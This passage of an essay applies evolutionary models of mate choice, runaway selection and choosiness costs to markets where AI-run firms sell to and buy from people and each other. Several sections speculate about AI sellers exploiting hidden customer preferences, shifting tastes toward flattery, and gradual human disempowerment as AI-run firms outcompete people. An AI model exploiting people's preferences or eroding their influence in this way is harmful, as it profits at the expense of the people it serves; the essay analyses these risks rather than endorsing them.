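The túngara females' preference was also very broad. In 31 experiments, Ryan and colleagues altered the calls, for example by replacing the chuck with bursts of white noise, other species' calls, or bells and whistles. Females found many of these additions attractive. Ryan concludes that many sounds might have worked as well as the chuck, which happened to come first. But Rosenthal and Ryan (2022), in *Sexual selection and the ascent of women*, point out that females are strict about the whine itself, so an unusual addition helps a male only if he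 gets the basic call right.

Customers insist that a parcel arrives, but they might also respond to many extras that no seller has tried. An AI-run firm could test thousands of messages in a day and keep the ones that work. Skyfall's Steve already selects its customer emails by results, so it could find such an extra without anyone knowing why customers respond to it.

Exploiting a preference does not necessarily harm the chooser. Female túngara frogs decide faster when one of two calls includes a chuck, and they better remember the location of a call with several chucks. Ryan and Molly Cummings reviewed hundreds of cases in which males exploit hidden preferences and found that these preferences mostly seem to help females find a mate. A shorter search gives predators less time to strike. A catchy shop sign can similarly save customers time. But Ryan warns that many human industries exploit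 hidden sexual preferences for profit.

Female splitfin fish lose more from their bias. Males have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva, and females respond to it as they would to food. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* explains that the bands distract females from real prey, and that females have evolved to need a stronger stimulus before they respond. Choosers can therefore become harder to exploit. People can learn this resistance faster than fish evolve it, but AI sellers can also change their methods faster than tail bands evolve.

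*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will protect themselves by copying one another. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will imitate those who are flourishing. This should help against a ruinous addiction, but it seems less likely to help against a slowly growing taste for flattery, which might leave nobody looking worse off than their neighbours.

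*Also very rough response* doubts that consumers' spending can keep culture from going wrong, because culture largely determines what consumers want. People with almost no money can already influence a billionaire's opinions through social media. A reply in the same discussion notes that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. But a shareholder may want the profits from clickbait without wanting to live among people who like it.

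### Replacement

A population's tastes can also change without any individual changing its own. When German cockroaches court, the male offers the female a sugary secretion, and she feeds on it while he positions himself to mate. Pest controllers used glucose in poisoned bait, which killed cockroaches that liked glucose and spared those that disliked it. A female's saliva turns the maltose in the secretion into glucose, so females that disliked glucose also rejected ordinary males.

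*Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal, 2023) compared ordinary males with males from a strain exposed to poisoned bait for about 150 generations. The selected males produced more maltotriose, a sugar that saliva breaks down less easily. With females that disliked glucose, they also started mating sooner, before the female could leave. Interbreeding the two strains showed that neither courtship trait was genetically linked to the dislike of glucose, so the males had apparently adapted to the females' new taste.

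The female cockroaches still chose among courting males, but pest controllers had unintentionally changed what the females liked. Competition for wealth could have a similar effect on customers. If buyers who care only about price grow richer than buyers who enjoy play, firms will adapt to the richer group. The buyers who enjoy play may then find fewer playful shops, even if they like them as much as ever.

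*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against independent AI agents. If these teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well. People who let AI make more of their decisions would then take business from those who didn't, so delegation would lead to replacement.

Despite its doubts, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how this could happen to owners. People who are wary of AI would start fewer AI companies, so they would own less of the growing economy. Some would join in to keep their share and then adopt beliefs that made their new behaviour seem sensible.

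### When a change of taste is a loss

People's tastes have always changed, and few people regret most of the changes. Parents give their children different names from the ones earlier generations liked. Other animals' preferences also change with experience. Rosenthal and Ryan note that intense courtship displays startle young female satin bowerbirds but attract older ones. If future customers prefer quiet, efficient shops to playful ones, they will get the shops they want, and it is not obvious that this harms anyone.

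A commenter on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that people who lose control to AI systems might come to regard them as people too, and be glad to share the future with them. The commenter compares this to the many 18th-century aristocrats who benefited from industrial reform and came to care more about other people's welfare than about their own class's dominance. Others in the discussion object that such reasoning could justify any outcome, because if changing one's values is enough to make a result good, people could simply learn to enjoy poverty.

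Another objection is that AI may remove a safeguard that limited past changes in people's preferences. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, because a culture that ruined its workers would lose out to others. Once AI does the work, an economy could thrive even while people's tastes made their lives worse.

Whether a change in preferences is a loss therefore depends partly on how it happens. Preference drift, a lasting movement away from what people now want, can be random or directed. It is random when chance determines which tastes spread, for example as people copy one another, and directed when something such as advertising or the training of AI buyers consistently pushes tastes one way. In considered revision, people instead change their minds for reasons they would still accept if they knew how the change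 had come about.

Random and directed change can be hard to tell apart. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts how researchers compared the popularity of first names, dog breeds and songs with simulations of random copying, and concluded that chance was important. Later studies challenged this. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found that names rise and fall in an almost entirely predictable way, much like an infection, even though the way popularity is distributed across names at any one time looks random. Customers' taste for playful shops could likewise seem to fade by chance when sellers or AI buyers were causing the decline.

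Random drift seems the mildest kind of loss because nobody exploits the choosers, though things people now love could still disappear without anyone deciding that they should. Directed change is worse when it benefits whoever directs it and not the people whose tastes change. But it can also be welcome, as when a music teacher trains a pupil to hear more in a piece and the pupil is later grateful.

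When people change their preferences after careful thought, it is hard to call the change a loss, but it is also hard to tell when this has happened. People may sincerely endorse a belief they adopted because it excused what they were already doing. Their approval of their new tastes is also weak evidence if the influence that changed those tastes also changed the standards they use to judge them.

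A commenter on *Also very rough response* compares AI persuaders to Voltaire, whom French aristocrats read even though his work was hostile to them. Few writers on the aristocrats' side were as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so people could hear equally engaging arguments for keeping their influence even if only 1 percent of AI writers were on their side. The commenter hopes that people would then give up power only when that was the right choice. This would require people to encounter both sides, but many might let an AI system choose what they read.

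## Whether preferences and traits can escalate together without shared genes

Firms can adapt to buyers' preferences, and advertising, training or shifts in wealth can change those preferences. In Fisher's runaway process, a preference and the preferred trait change together, each strengthening selection for the other. If customers and AI-run firms affected each other this way, a mild taste for playful shops could grow into a demand for extravagantly playful ones. Otherwise, customers would be more like bees choosing flowers, and could change firms only as far as their existing tastes allowed.

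### Fisher's runaway in equations

Fisher described the process in words, and for half a century nobody could confirm that it would work. Lande (1981) confirmed it with a mathematical model of species in which males contribute only genes and each female has many males to choose from. If the trait is tail length, for example, females' preference makes tails longer, while natural selection works against tails too long to survive with.

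The outcome depends on two genetic quantities. The variance, *G*, measures how much males' tail lengths differ because of their genes. The covariance, *B*, measures how strongly genes for long tails go together with genes for preferring them. *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004) explains how biologists could estimate both. They would breed a series of males and compare the tails of each male's sons with the preferences of his daughters. If males with longer-tailed sons also tend to have daughters who prefer longer tails, *B* is positive.

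Fisher saw that mate choice creates this covariance. When a female who prefers long tails mates with a long-tailed male, their offspring inherit genes for both the tail and the preference, even if those genes sit on different chromosomes. Sons carry the preference genes and daughters carry the tail genes without expressing them.

Let β stand for the net selection on tails. In each generation the average tail changes by ½*G*β and the average preference by ½*B*β. The factor of ½ appears because selection acts only on males. The preference changes even though females gain nothing from having it. Lande and Arnold (1985) point out that such a preference can evolve only by chance or through its genetic link to something else under selection. Dividing the change in preference by the change in tail shows that the preference moves *B*/*G* units for every unit the tail moves.

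The pressures on tails can balance at many lengths, because a stronger taste for long tails can offset a greater danger from them. On a graph of average preference against average tail length, these equilibria form a line. Its slope is how much the preference must rise to support one more unit of tail length. A population that strays from the line returns to it if *B*/*G* is less than the slope, and moves away faster and faster if *B*/*G* is greater.

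### One population that settles and one that runs away

Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, use a version of the model in which each female has a favourite tail length and likes a male less the further he is from it. Measure tails in centimetres beyond the length that is best for survival. If *z* is the average tail and *y* the average favourite, the selection on tails is

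β = (*y* − *z*)/ν² − *z*/ω²

The first term is the pull towards what females like, and the second is the pull back towards safety. The number ν² is large if females tolerate tails far from their favourite, and ω² is large if long tails are only slightly dangerous. Setting β to zero gives the line of equilibria, *y* = (1 + ν²/ω²)*z*.

With made-up values of 10 for ν² and 50 for ω², the slope is 1.2. Tails 10 cm longer than the safest length are therefore in balance if females, on average, prefer them 12 cm longer than that length. If chance raises the average preference to 13 cm, selection on tails rises from 0 to 0.1, and they begin to grow.

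If *G* is 4 and *B* is 2, then *B*/*G* is 0.5, well below the slope. The average tail grows by 0.2 cm in the next generation and the average favourite by 0.1 cm. But the favourite would have to grow by 0.24 cm to support another 0.2 cm of tail, so tails grow more slowly in each generation and eventually stop.

If *B* is 6 instead, *B*/*G* is 1.5. The favourite rises by 0.3 cm, which is more than the 0.24 cm needed, so tails grow faster in the next generation.

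| Generation | Average tail, *B* = 2 | Average favourite, *B* = 2 | Average tail, *B* = 6 | Average favourite, *B* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 cm | 13.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 13.0 cm |
| 10 | 11.1 cm | 13.6 cm | 12.6 cm | 17.0 cm |
| 20 | 11.4 cm | 13.7 cm | 17.4 cm | 24.0 cm |
| 50 | 11.4 cm | 13.7 cm | 68.1 cm | 100.1 cm |

Runaway can also shrink a trait. If chance had lowered the favourite tail length to 11 cm, tails in the population with the larger *B* would have shortened at an accelerating rate.

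A runaway needs fairly unusual genetics. The covariance *B* can be no larger than √(*GH*), where *H* is the genetic variance in preferences. For *B*/*G* to exceed 1.2, preferences would need more than 1.44 times as much genetic variance as tails, even if the two sets of genes were perfectly correlated. Mead and Arnold found that runaway is possible in every kind of model they reviewed, but they suspect that stable outcomes are more common in nature because such outcomes need less extreme values. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* (2014) used simulations to generate the genetic values, and those values never met the condition for runaway under one form of preference.

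Evidence from animals is mixed. Uyeda and colleagues cite experiments in which breeding from males with particular ornaments also shifted females' preferences within a few generations, as expected if *B* is positive. But Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, list studies of junglefowl, collared flycatchers and a fruit fly species that found less covariance than expected, or none.

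Preferences and traits can also drift together without a runaway. Every point on a stable line is in balance, so nothing stops a population from drifting along it. Uyeda and colleagues simulated pairs of populations that started out identical. Within about a thousand generations, chance alone could make a pair so different that females from one would rarely accept males from the other, even in populations of a thousand or more breeding animals.

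### The missing covariance

Bshary and Noë see covariance as a crucial difference between sexual selection and the markets they study. They argued in 2003 that covariance is unlikely to arise when partners trade instead of mating, especially when the partners belong to different species. The offspring of a parrotfish that prefers gentle cleaners may inherit its preference, but they inherit nothing from the cleaner.

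Without covariance, the preference in Lande's equations does not change as the trait evolves. In the example, the preferred tail length would remain at 13 cm and tails would settle at 13/1.2, or 10.8 cm. Choosers would still have lengthened the tails a little.

Customers and AI-run firms seem like two separate species, because customers' tastes and firms' habits have different sources. Customers get their tastes from their upbringing, their friends and what they have tried, while an AI-run firm gets its habits from a developer's training and an owner's instructions. A playful café that attracts customers may open a second branch, but opening it doesn't create more customers who like play. If nothing else links tastes to habits, customers' choices can make cafés more playful only until extra play costs more than people with today's tastes will pay.

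Firms can still escalate, because they also compete with one another. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* (2022) uses "runaway" for both arms races between competitors and feedback between choice and trait. Noë and Hammerstein's shadowbirds are in an arms race, because the snake's taste never changes.

An arms race can accelerate without any choosers. *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) models males that judge a rival's size from a signal, such as an earwig's forceps, and behave less aggressively if the rival's signal is larger than their own. Whether growth stops depends on how reliably the signal indicates size. In one example, signals and bodies reached a stable size when the genetic covariance between them was 0.4, but grew without limit when it was 0.8. Two AI-run firms might likewise keep raising their advertising budgets to discourage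 each other from entering a market. Growing extravagance among firms is therefore poor evidence that customers want more of it.

### Generous people with generous partners

Nesse responds to the missing covariance by arguing that partner choice can create one in behaviour. People with a lot to offer can be choosy, so generous people tend to end up with generous partners. The generosity a person gives therefore correlates with the generosity they receive.

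Pairing like with like can reverse which kind of person does better. Suppose half of a population gives its partners 6 units of help, the other half gives 2, and givers lose half a unit for each unit they give. If pairs form at random, everyone receives 4 units on average, so after subtracting what they lose by giving, generous people end up with 1 unit and stingy people with 3. If like pairs with like, generous people receive 6 and end up with 3, while stingy people receive 2 and end up with 1. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) reports that the freedom to leave a partner can by itself produce this sort of matching in a mixed population.

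But a correlation between partners differs from Lande's *B*, which measures how a preference and a trait are inherited together within the same individuals. Two friends who treat each other well do not produce offspring that combine one friend's standards with the other's generosity, and the correlation between them disappears if they part. For preferences and traits to keep escalating, the most generous people must also be the most demanding, and others must inherit or copy both qualities from them.

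Preferences and traits can escalate together without shared genes when everyone both chooses and is chosen, as in the simulation by McNamara and colleagues. This is much less likely in a café, where customers only choose. Nesse's reply works better for suppliers and distributors, because they can also choose their clients by turning away those who pay late.

### When a trait changes the preference for it

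A preference can also grow because choosers respond to what they encounter. Bailey and Moore give the example of the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations a mutation has left many males unable to sing, so females grow up hearing more or less song depending on the males' genes. What they hear affects which males they later accept, and females that have heard more attractive songs become choosier. If songs improve over the generations, females' standards will rise too, even if the genes for preference don't change.

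Bailey and Moore measure this response with a coefficient, ψ (psi), which is positive if meeting more of a trait strengthens the preference for it and negative if it weakens the preference. The preference now moves by *B*/*G* + ψ for each unit the trait moves, while the line of equilibria does not change. Runaway can therefore start without any covariance if ψ is greater than the slope of that line. Among populations of the cricket, ψ ranges from about −0.6 to 0.4, so preferences within one species can amplify a trait in some populations and dampen it in others.

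Bailey and Kölliker (2019), in *Social runaway*, extended the idea to partners that do not mate. Their model has two traits, a badge and a donation. A badge is anything that prompts others to help its owner, such as a chick's begging call. A donation is what an individual gives up to help. ψ measures how much an individual's donation changes when its partner's badge is one unit larger, and ranges from −1 to 1. For example, adult banded mongooses give more food to young that are not their own when those young beg more intensely.

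An escalation begins when individuals with larger-than-average badges get more help and leave more offspring, so badges grow. Donors then meet larger badges and, if ψ is positive, give more. The extra help increases the advantage of having a larger-than-average badge, so badges grow again. Larger badges also have greater drawbacks, since begging uses energy and can attract predators.

The process runs away if

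ψ + *B*/*G* > 2*c*/*b*

where *G* is now the genetic variance in badges, *B* is their covariance with donations, *b* is how much a donation benefits the recipient, and *c* is how quickly the costs of a badge mount up. Bailey and Kölliker consider a case in which *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, which makes the right-hand side 0.67. With no covariance, ψ has to be greater than that.

Suppose ψ is 0.8 and the average badge is one unit larger than is best for survival. Donors give 0.8 units more in response, which creates an upward pressure on badge size of 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Reduced survival creates a downward pressure of 2 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.20, so badges grow. Once they are two units too large, the pressures are 0.48 and 0.40, and the difference has doubled. If ψ were 0.5, the upward pressure at one unit would be 0.15, and badges would shrink back.

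Covariance still makes runaway easier when it is present. Bailey and Kölliker also consider a badge variance of 0.4 and a covariance of 0.15, which adds 0.375 to the left-hand side, so a ψ of about 0.3 would be enough for runaway. Runaway becomes less likely if even small donations are expensive.

Researchers have found values of ψ between −0.96 and 0.93 for guppies. In two studies of fruit flies, the values ran from −0.49 to 0.42 and from 0.18 to 0.54. A ψ above 0.67 is therefore high but possible. These figures describe other kinds of behaviour in other animals, so they show only that values as high as the model requires have been observed somewhere.

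Bailey and Kölliker modelled a single population, in which every individual has both traits. But when *B* is zero, the escalation depends only on donors responding to the badges they meet and on badges being inherited, so it should also work between two species, or between customers and firms. A shop's playful manner would be the badge, and the extra money customers spend because of it would be the donation. The badge would be inherited when owners copied the manner of successful shops.

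Whether ψ is positive for customers probably depends on the trait. People who have learned to tell good coffee from bad often want better coffee and will pay for it. Jokes may work the other way, because the twentieth funny delivery email is less welcome than the first. A firm's owner could estimate ψ by showing some customers a more playful version of the shop for a month and others the plain version, then comparing how much each group spends at other playful shops.

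Customers can also raise their standards without spending more. Someone used to next-day delivery may abandon a slow shop but refuse to pay extra for a fast one. This is closer to the crickets, whose rising standards redistribute matings among males without adding any. Firms could escalate for a while by taking customers from one another, but each improvement would reduce their margins, and they would have to stop once the margins were gone.

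### Tastes that people pick up by watching

Animals often learn which mates to prefer by watching others choose. Reviews of experiments have found that a female who sees others choose a male is 2.7 to 2.8 times more likely to choose him or one who resembles him. In *Inferred Attractiveness* (2023), DuVal, Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked what happens to preferences if females learn them only this way.

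Suppose an adult female picks a male for his red feathers, and he also has an unusually long tail. A young female watching cannot tell what attracted the adult. In the model, she assumes it was whatever most distinguishes him from other males, so she learns to like long tails. Each male has two traits, each of which comes in two variants, and every young female who sees a male being chosen comes to prefer the rarer of his two variants.

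As a result, fashions changed repeatedly. A preference makes the preferred variant more common and so less distinctive, and the next observers then credit something else. When differences in survival mattered more than preferences, nearly all the females could switch from one trait to the other at once, until one trait stopped varying. When preferences mattered more, females disagreed about what was attractive and all the variants persisted.

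The model could not have produced ever longer tails, because each trait comes in only two forms, but it suggests why learned tastes might shift from one trait to another instead of favouring ever more extreme versions of the same one. A café may be full because its coffee is good, but passers-by notice its odd green lamps. Other cafés buy green lamps, and within a year the lamps no longer distinguish any of them. Customers who learned like this would keep cafés inventive, but they would not reliably reward generosity, because they would lose interest in it as soon as most cafés were generous.

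In their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described a cultural process much closer to Fisher's. People often imitate someone who seems successful, and they judge success by a visible sign, such as dress. They may then pick up both the sign and the admiration for it from the same person. This produces a preference–trait covariance through imitation instead of genetic inheritance. Boyd and Richerson suggested that this process could explain why men on the Pacific island of Pohnpei competed for prestige by growing enormous yams.

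Imitation could link customers' preferences to firms' traits if some people are both customers and owners. A woman who loves a playful café might open a similar one, and her regulars might come to share her taste. AI-run firms could weaken this link. An AI manager that copies a rival's jokes because they increase sales doesn't acquire a taste for them, and it doesn't visit other cafés as a customer, where it could influence the other customers.

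### When escalation uses up the gain

If preferences and generosity escalate together, the result can be bad for everyone. Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, modelled a population in which individuals compete to be chosen as partners by investing more in cooperation. The easier it is to change partners, the more they invest. If they can change partners without any loss, they invest so much that they would do just as well without cooperating.

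Suppose, for example, that each partner gains 4 units for every unit of effort the other makes, and loses units equal to the square of its own effort.

| Effort each partner makes | Gain from the other's effort | Cost of own effort | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Pairs do best when each partner makes 2 units of effort. But an individual that holds out for a partner who makes 3 gains 4 more units of payoff, and it loses almost nothing by waiting if new partners are easy to find. Once most individuals hold out, those that make only 2 units of effort get no partner and earn nothing. So they raise their effort to 3, which uses up 5 more units of payoff but still leaves them with 3. The same reasoning then applies at 3, and effort keeps rising until about 4, where having a partner is no better than being alone.

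Geoffroy and colleagues then let individuals adjust their standards to their own effort. Those that make 3 units of effort wait for partners that make 3, and those that make 2 accept partners that make 2. Individuals therefore pair with others that make the same effort. Pairs at 2 do better than pairs at 3, and selection favours the level that is best for both partners. As changing partners gets easier, cooperation approaches that level instead of exceeding it.

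The matching of generous people that Nesse describes makes generosity worthwhile, but in Geoffroy and colleagues' model it also keeps generosity from becoming extravagant. Matching may therefore do more to keep good treatment stable than to produce anything like a peacock's train.

Escalation has other limits even when standards are fixed. According to a published assessment of the paper by Geoffroy and colleagues, escalation needs long partnerships, which make a good partner worth waiting for, and frequent meetings with new candidates. An individual may also die while searching. The available candidates tend to be less cooperative than average, because the most cooperative ones already have partners.

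Partners must also have something to do together. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated 100 individuals that shared patches of food. Self-interest would lead each to invest 5 units in the shared work, but the group did best at 10. When each patch suited two individuals, they invested more than 5 only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for everyone to work in pairs. With fewer patches, every patch was crowded and nobody wanted to attract another partner. AI-run consultancies might have as little reason to court one another if a hundred of them had only ten contracts to share.

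Competition for partners also improves only what partners can see. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) finds that individuals who can easily replace a partner have less reason to protect the one they have. They help when someone is watching, because that attracts other partners, and help less when nobody is. A partner in serious trouble may then have no one left to help it. An AI-run supplier in such a market might answer every message within seconds but drop a client whose warehouse has just burned down.

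Consumer markets differ from these models because customers pay money instead of making an effort in return. Customers expect less when they pay less, which should restrain escalation much as matching does. This restraint will be weaker where the price is hidden or somebody else is paying, as when backers keep a shop open and customers get used to generosity that no ordinary shop could afford. Even then, some of what firms spend reaches customers as better service, whereas the partners in the table above end up with nothing.

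### AI-run firms that buy as well as sell

Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, chooses suppliers and competes to be chosen by customers. Most firms do both, but they usually buy and sell different things. A café's manager may choose coffee beans on price and attract customers with music. Its preference in suppliers is then unrelated to the trait that attracts customers, and copying the manager would create no useful covariance between the two.

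Preferences and traits are more likely to covary among firms that buy the kind of thing they sell. Design agencies hire other agencies, software companies use one another's tools, and wholesalers trade among themselves. Suppose an AI-run agency writes playful proposals and prefers subcontractors who do the same. If its owner copies its AI system into ten new agencies, the copies will have both the playful style and the preference for it.

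Unlike mating, copying does not combine two agencies that work together into a third with one's taste and the other's manner. Each is copied separately, so their partnership does not create covariance between taste and manner, though copying preserves any that already exists. Moore and colleagues point out that in sexual reproduction, the reshuffling of genes in each generation breaks up the covariance that mate choice creates. They add that covariance is likely to be much larger when the same genes affect both traits.

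An AI model that writes proposals for the seller and judges them for the buyer resembles a gene that affects both a trait and the preference for it. An update that made the model write longer, warmer proposals might also make it rate such proposals more highly. This would matter most if models favour text like their own. A developer could then complete the feedback loop by training the next version on the proposals that won contracts.

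Lande's condition suggests that the outcome depends on how much buyers' preferences shift when proposals change. Suppose buyers' favourite length must rise by 12 percent to sustain a 10 percent increase in proposal length. If an update that lengthens proposals by 10 percent raises the favourite length by only 5 percent, proposals will soon settle at a new length. If the favourite rises by 15 percent, there will be pressure for the next version to write even longer proposals. Using one model for both buying and selling makes a link between buyers' preferences and proposal style likely, but escalation also requires that link to be strong.

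Buyers' choices can drive an escalation only if firms differ. If every agency ran identical copies of one model, any change would come from the developer. Escalation is more plausible when firms use several versions of a model, or give one model different instructions, and then copy whichever does best. It could also be quick, since a system like Steve, revised once a day, would get through the fifty generations in the table of tail lengths in about seven weeks.

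People take part in such a market mainly as paying customers. Longer proposals take more computing to write and read, and the cost eventually reaches whoever buys the finished design. Customers who can switch to a cheaper agency limit the escalation, much as predators limit the frogs' calls. Their influence weakens with each AI-run firm between them and the proposals, because waste by a firm three suppliers back may add only a few cents to the final price.

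Owners could also apply the result of Geoffroy and colleagues directly. An AI buyer that can compare a thousand suppliers with little effort is close to the frictionless chooser whose fixed standards use up the whole gain. Its owner could tell it to expect from partners roughly what the firm offers, for example by accepting 30-day payment terms from clients if the firm takes 30 days to pay its suppliers. An owner who did this alone might miss some bargains, but if most trading partners did the same, a firm that demanded far more than it gave would find few good partners.

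An owner who suspects that the buyer's taste and the seller's manner are changing together can test this by keeping an old version of the buyer's model and having it judge the new proposals. If the old version also rates them above last year's, they may be better, or they may exploit a taste that has not changed. If only the current version prefers them, the buyer's taste has changed along with the seller's manner.

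## Whether choosers can afford to keep choosing

Testing an AI buyer's taste against an older model takes time and computing power. Choosing a café takes less, but someone who wants a charming one may have to walk farther and pay more for the coffee. Animals that compare mates lose time and energy and risk meeting predators. Selection therefore acts on choosers too. If people who look for charm fall behind those who ignore it, the preference could lose its influence even if nobody stops liking charm.

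### How a small cost can remove a preference

In Lande's version of Fisher's runaway, a female loses nothing by being choosy. The biologist Andrew Pomiankowski showed in 1987 that if she does lose something, the preference disappears and the ornament shrinks back to whatever size is best for survival. Day (2000) points out in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences* that this happens however small the loss.

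A female gains nothing herself from preferring long tails. Offspring tend to inherit the preference along with long tails, so it spreads only while selection is making tails longer. Tails eventually stop lengthening, when the added danger to males offsets the extra matings. Females who choose less strongly then leave slightly more offspring, so the preference weakens. Long tails bring fewer matings as a result and begin to shorten. The tail and the preference decline together until females mate at random.

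Day's equations show why nothing stops the decline. As before, *G* is the variance in tails, *H* is the variance in preferences, *B* is their covariance and β is the net selection on tails. If *p* is the strength of the preference and *b* measures the cost of choosing, then in each generation

change in average tail = *G*β − *Bbp*

change in average preference = *B*β − *Hbp*

with the earlier factor of ½ absorbed into β and *b*. Unless the genes for tails and preferences are perfectly correlated, both changes can be zero only when β and *p* are both zero. Lande's whole line of equilibria shrinks to a single point, at which females have no preference.

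Preference is lost more slowly when choosing reduces fitness only slightly. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) divides the process into two phases. Tails and preferences first move quickly to the line, almost as if choosing did not reduce fitness, and then move slowly along it towards zero. If 1 percent of the remaining preference is lost in each generation, half of it is gone after 69 generations. At 0.1 percent, the same loss takes about 690 generations.

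### What keeps costly preferences going

For a while, these results made biologists lose interest in Fisher's idea. Mead and Arnold recount that interest returned when later models showed that runaway can happen even if choosing lowers the chooser's survival or reproduction.

One such model came from Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee in 1991, and it applies to traits that tend to decay unless females choose them. Mutations are more likely to spoil an elaborate tail than to improve it. They therefore keep pulling tails below the length at which attractiveness and danger balance, and selection keeps pulling tails back up. Because preferences and tails go together, that upward pull also supports the preference. If mutation shortens the average tail by *u* in each generation, Day's equations give a lasting preference of

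*p* = *Bu* / [*b*(*GH* − *B*²)]

The preference that survives doubles if the decay doubles, and halves if choosers lose twice as much by choosing. Tazzyman and colleagues find it plausible that mutations mostly spoil an already exaggerated tail, but see no obvious reason for such a bias when a tail is at its safest length.

A firm's generosity can decay too. An owner might trim the refund budget every quarter, a model update might make replies curter, or an AI manager might forget a policy, as Luna did with the attendance policy. If generous firms keep becoming less generous, customers who check benefit directly because they find the ones that are still generous, so their response doesn't depend on genetic covariance.

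AI could reduce this kind of decay by making copies more exact. But customers gain nothing by comparing identical firms, so exact copying could also weaken the vigilance that keeps firms generous.

Day's own solution depends on geography. If long tails are safer at one end of a species' range than at the other, movement between places keeps bringing in males whose tails don't suit local conditions. Selection on tails therefore never quite stops, and it maintains female preferences even though choosing lowers a female's fitness. In the basic case these preferences average zero across the range, because females favour longer tails in some places and shorter ones in others. Similarly, if a chain installed the same joking AI manager everywhere, some of its branches would be in towns where customers prefer quiet service. Customers in every town would have a reason to be choosy, but they would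 not all push the chain towards playfulness.

Choosing may also become easier once it has made the preferred trait common. Kokko, Booksmythe and Jennions (2015), in *Mate‐sampling costs and sexy sons*, note that most models assume a fixed cost of choosing. When they derived the cost from how females find mates, the preference and the preferred trait could both persist, even without biased mutation. If most males satisfy a female's standard, she can usually accept the first one she meets. Similarly, a customer in a town full of friendly cafés gives up almost nothing by insisting on friendliness.

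A preference whose benefits don't justify searching can also survive alongside one whose benefits do. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, simulated populations of 1,000 animals in which females could inspect more suitors but had fewer offspring if they did. Some ornaments indicated a male's ability to acquire resources, and others were arbitrary. When all the ornaments were arbitrary, females largely stopped searching once the penalty for searching passed 0.0001 on the model's scale. When the ornaments indicated quality, females were still searching at 0.01, a hundred times as high. When both kinds were present, females searching for quality also chose according to their arbitrary tastes, so arbitrary ornaments flourished too.

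Someone who interviews three plumbers because a bad one could flood the kitchen can also pick the one who makes them laugh. This weakens Miller's argument that partner choice favours reliability but not charm. Reliable audits could make choosing for charm either less common or more common. A customer who trusts the certificate might hire the first plumber on the list without meeting any, or might use the time they would have spent worrying about floods to look for good company.

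### Spending on a taste and investing by one

Selection on customers' and investors' tastes works mostly through money. A taste for charming cafés, for example, doesn't usually lead people to have fewer children. This selection affects spending and investing very differently.

Suppose two women each earn $50,000 a year and spend $1,000 of it on coffee. One buys 250 cups at $4 from a plain chain. The other buys 200 cups at $5 from a café with live music. The second woman drinks less coffee, but next year both earn $50,000 again and have the same savings. She can support the café for the rest of her life without losing influence as a customer. She ends up poorer only if the music leads her to spend more in total.

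An investor who accepts a lower return has less to invest the following year, and the shortfall compounds. Suppose two funds start with $1 million each and reinvest everything. One buys whatever pays best and earns 6 percent a year, while the other backs only firms that treat customers generously and earns 5 percent.

| Years | Fund earning 6% | Fund earning 5% | Choosier fund's share of the total |
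|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 10 | $1.8 million | $1.6 million | 48% |
| 35 | $7.7 million | $5.5 million | 42% |
| 70 | $59.1 million | $30.4 million | 34% |
| 140 | $3,490 million | $926 million | 21% |

After 70 years the choosier fund is 30 times its original size, but it holds only about a third of the two funds' combined wealth. It can finance a larger number of generous firms than before, but it has less influence over which firms get capital overall.

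The second fund's owners can make up the difference by withdrawing less. If the first fund's owners withdraw 1 percent of it each year to live on and the second fund's owners withdraw nothing, the two funds grow at almost exactly the same rate.

The decline also requires each fortune to stay with owners of the same taste. Suppose new heirs take over both fortunes every 35 years, and their tastes are unrelated to their parents'. The choosier owners' share falls to 42 percent and then, on average, returns to half when the heirs take over. A fund that follows a written rule, or an AI system that invests by one, could keep the same taste for centuries, which would give selection much longer to act.

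### What markets select for

According to a related idea in economics, the market selection hypothesis, traders who make bad decisions lose wealth and therefore influence on prices. This process selects among investors, whereas partner choice selects among the firms seeking their money.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates the hypothesis with traders who bet on which of two events will happen. Each round, traders spend a fixed fraction of their wealth and split the rest between the two bets in proportion to how likely they think each event is. The price of a bet that pays $1 if an event happens is then the average of the probabilities the traders assign to that event, weighted by their wealth.

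Suppose event A happens 60 percent of the time. One trader knows this, while an equally rich trader thinks the chance is 50 percent, so a bet on A costs 55 cents. When A happens, the informed trader's stake grows by 9 percent and the mistaken trader's shrinks by 9 percent. When A doesn't happen, the informed trader loses 11 percent and the mistaken one gains 11 percent. Because A happens more often than not, the informed trader will typically have about 88 percent of the wealth after 100 rounds, and the price will have risen to about 59 cents.

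The calculation assumes that both traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

*s* = log β − *I*

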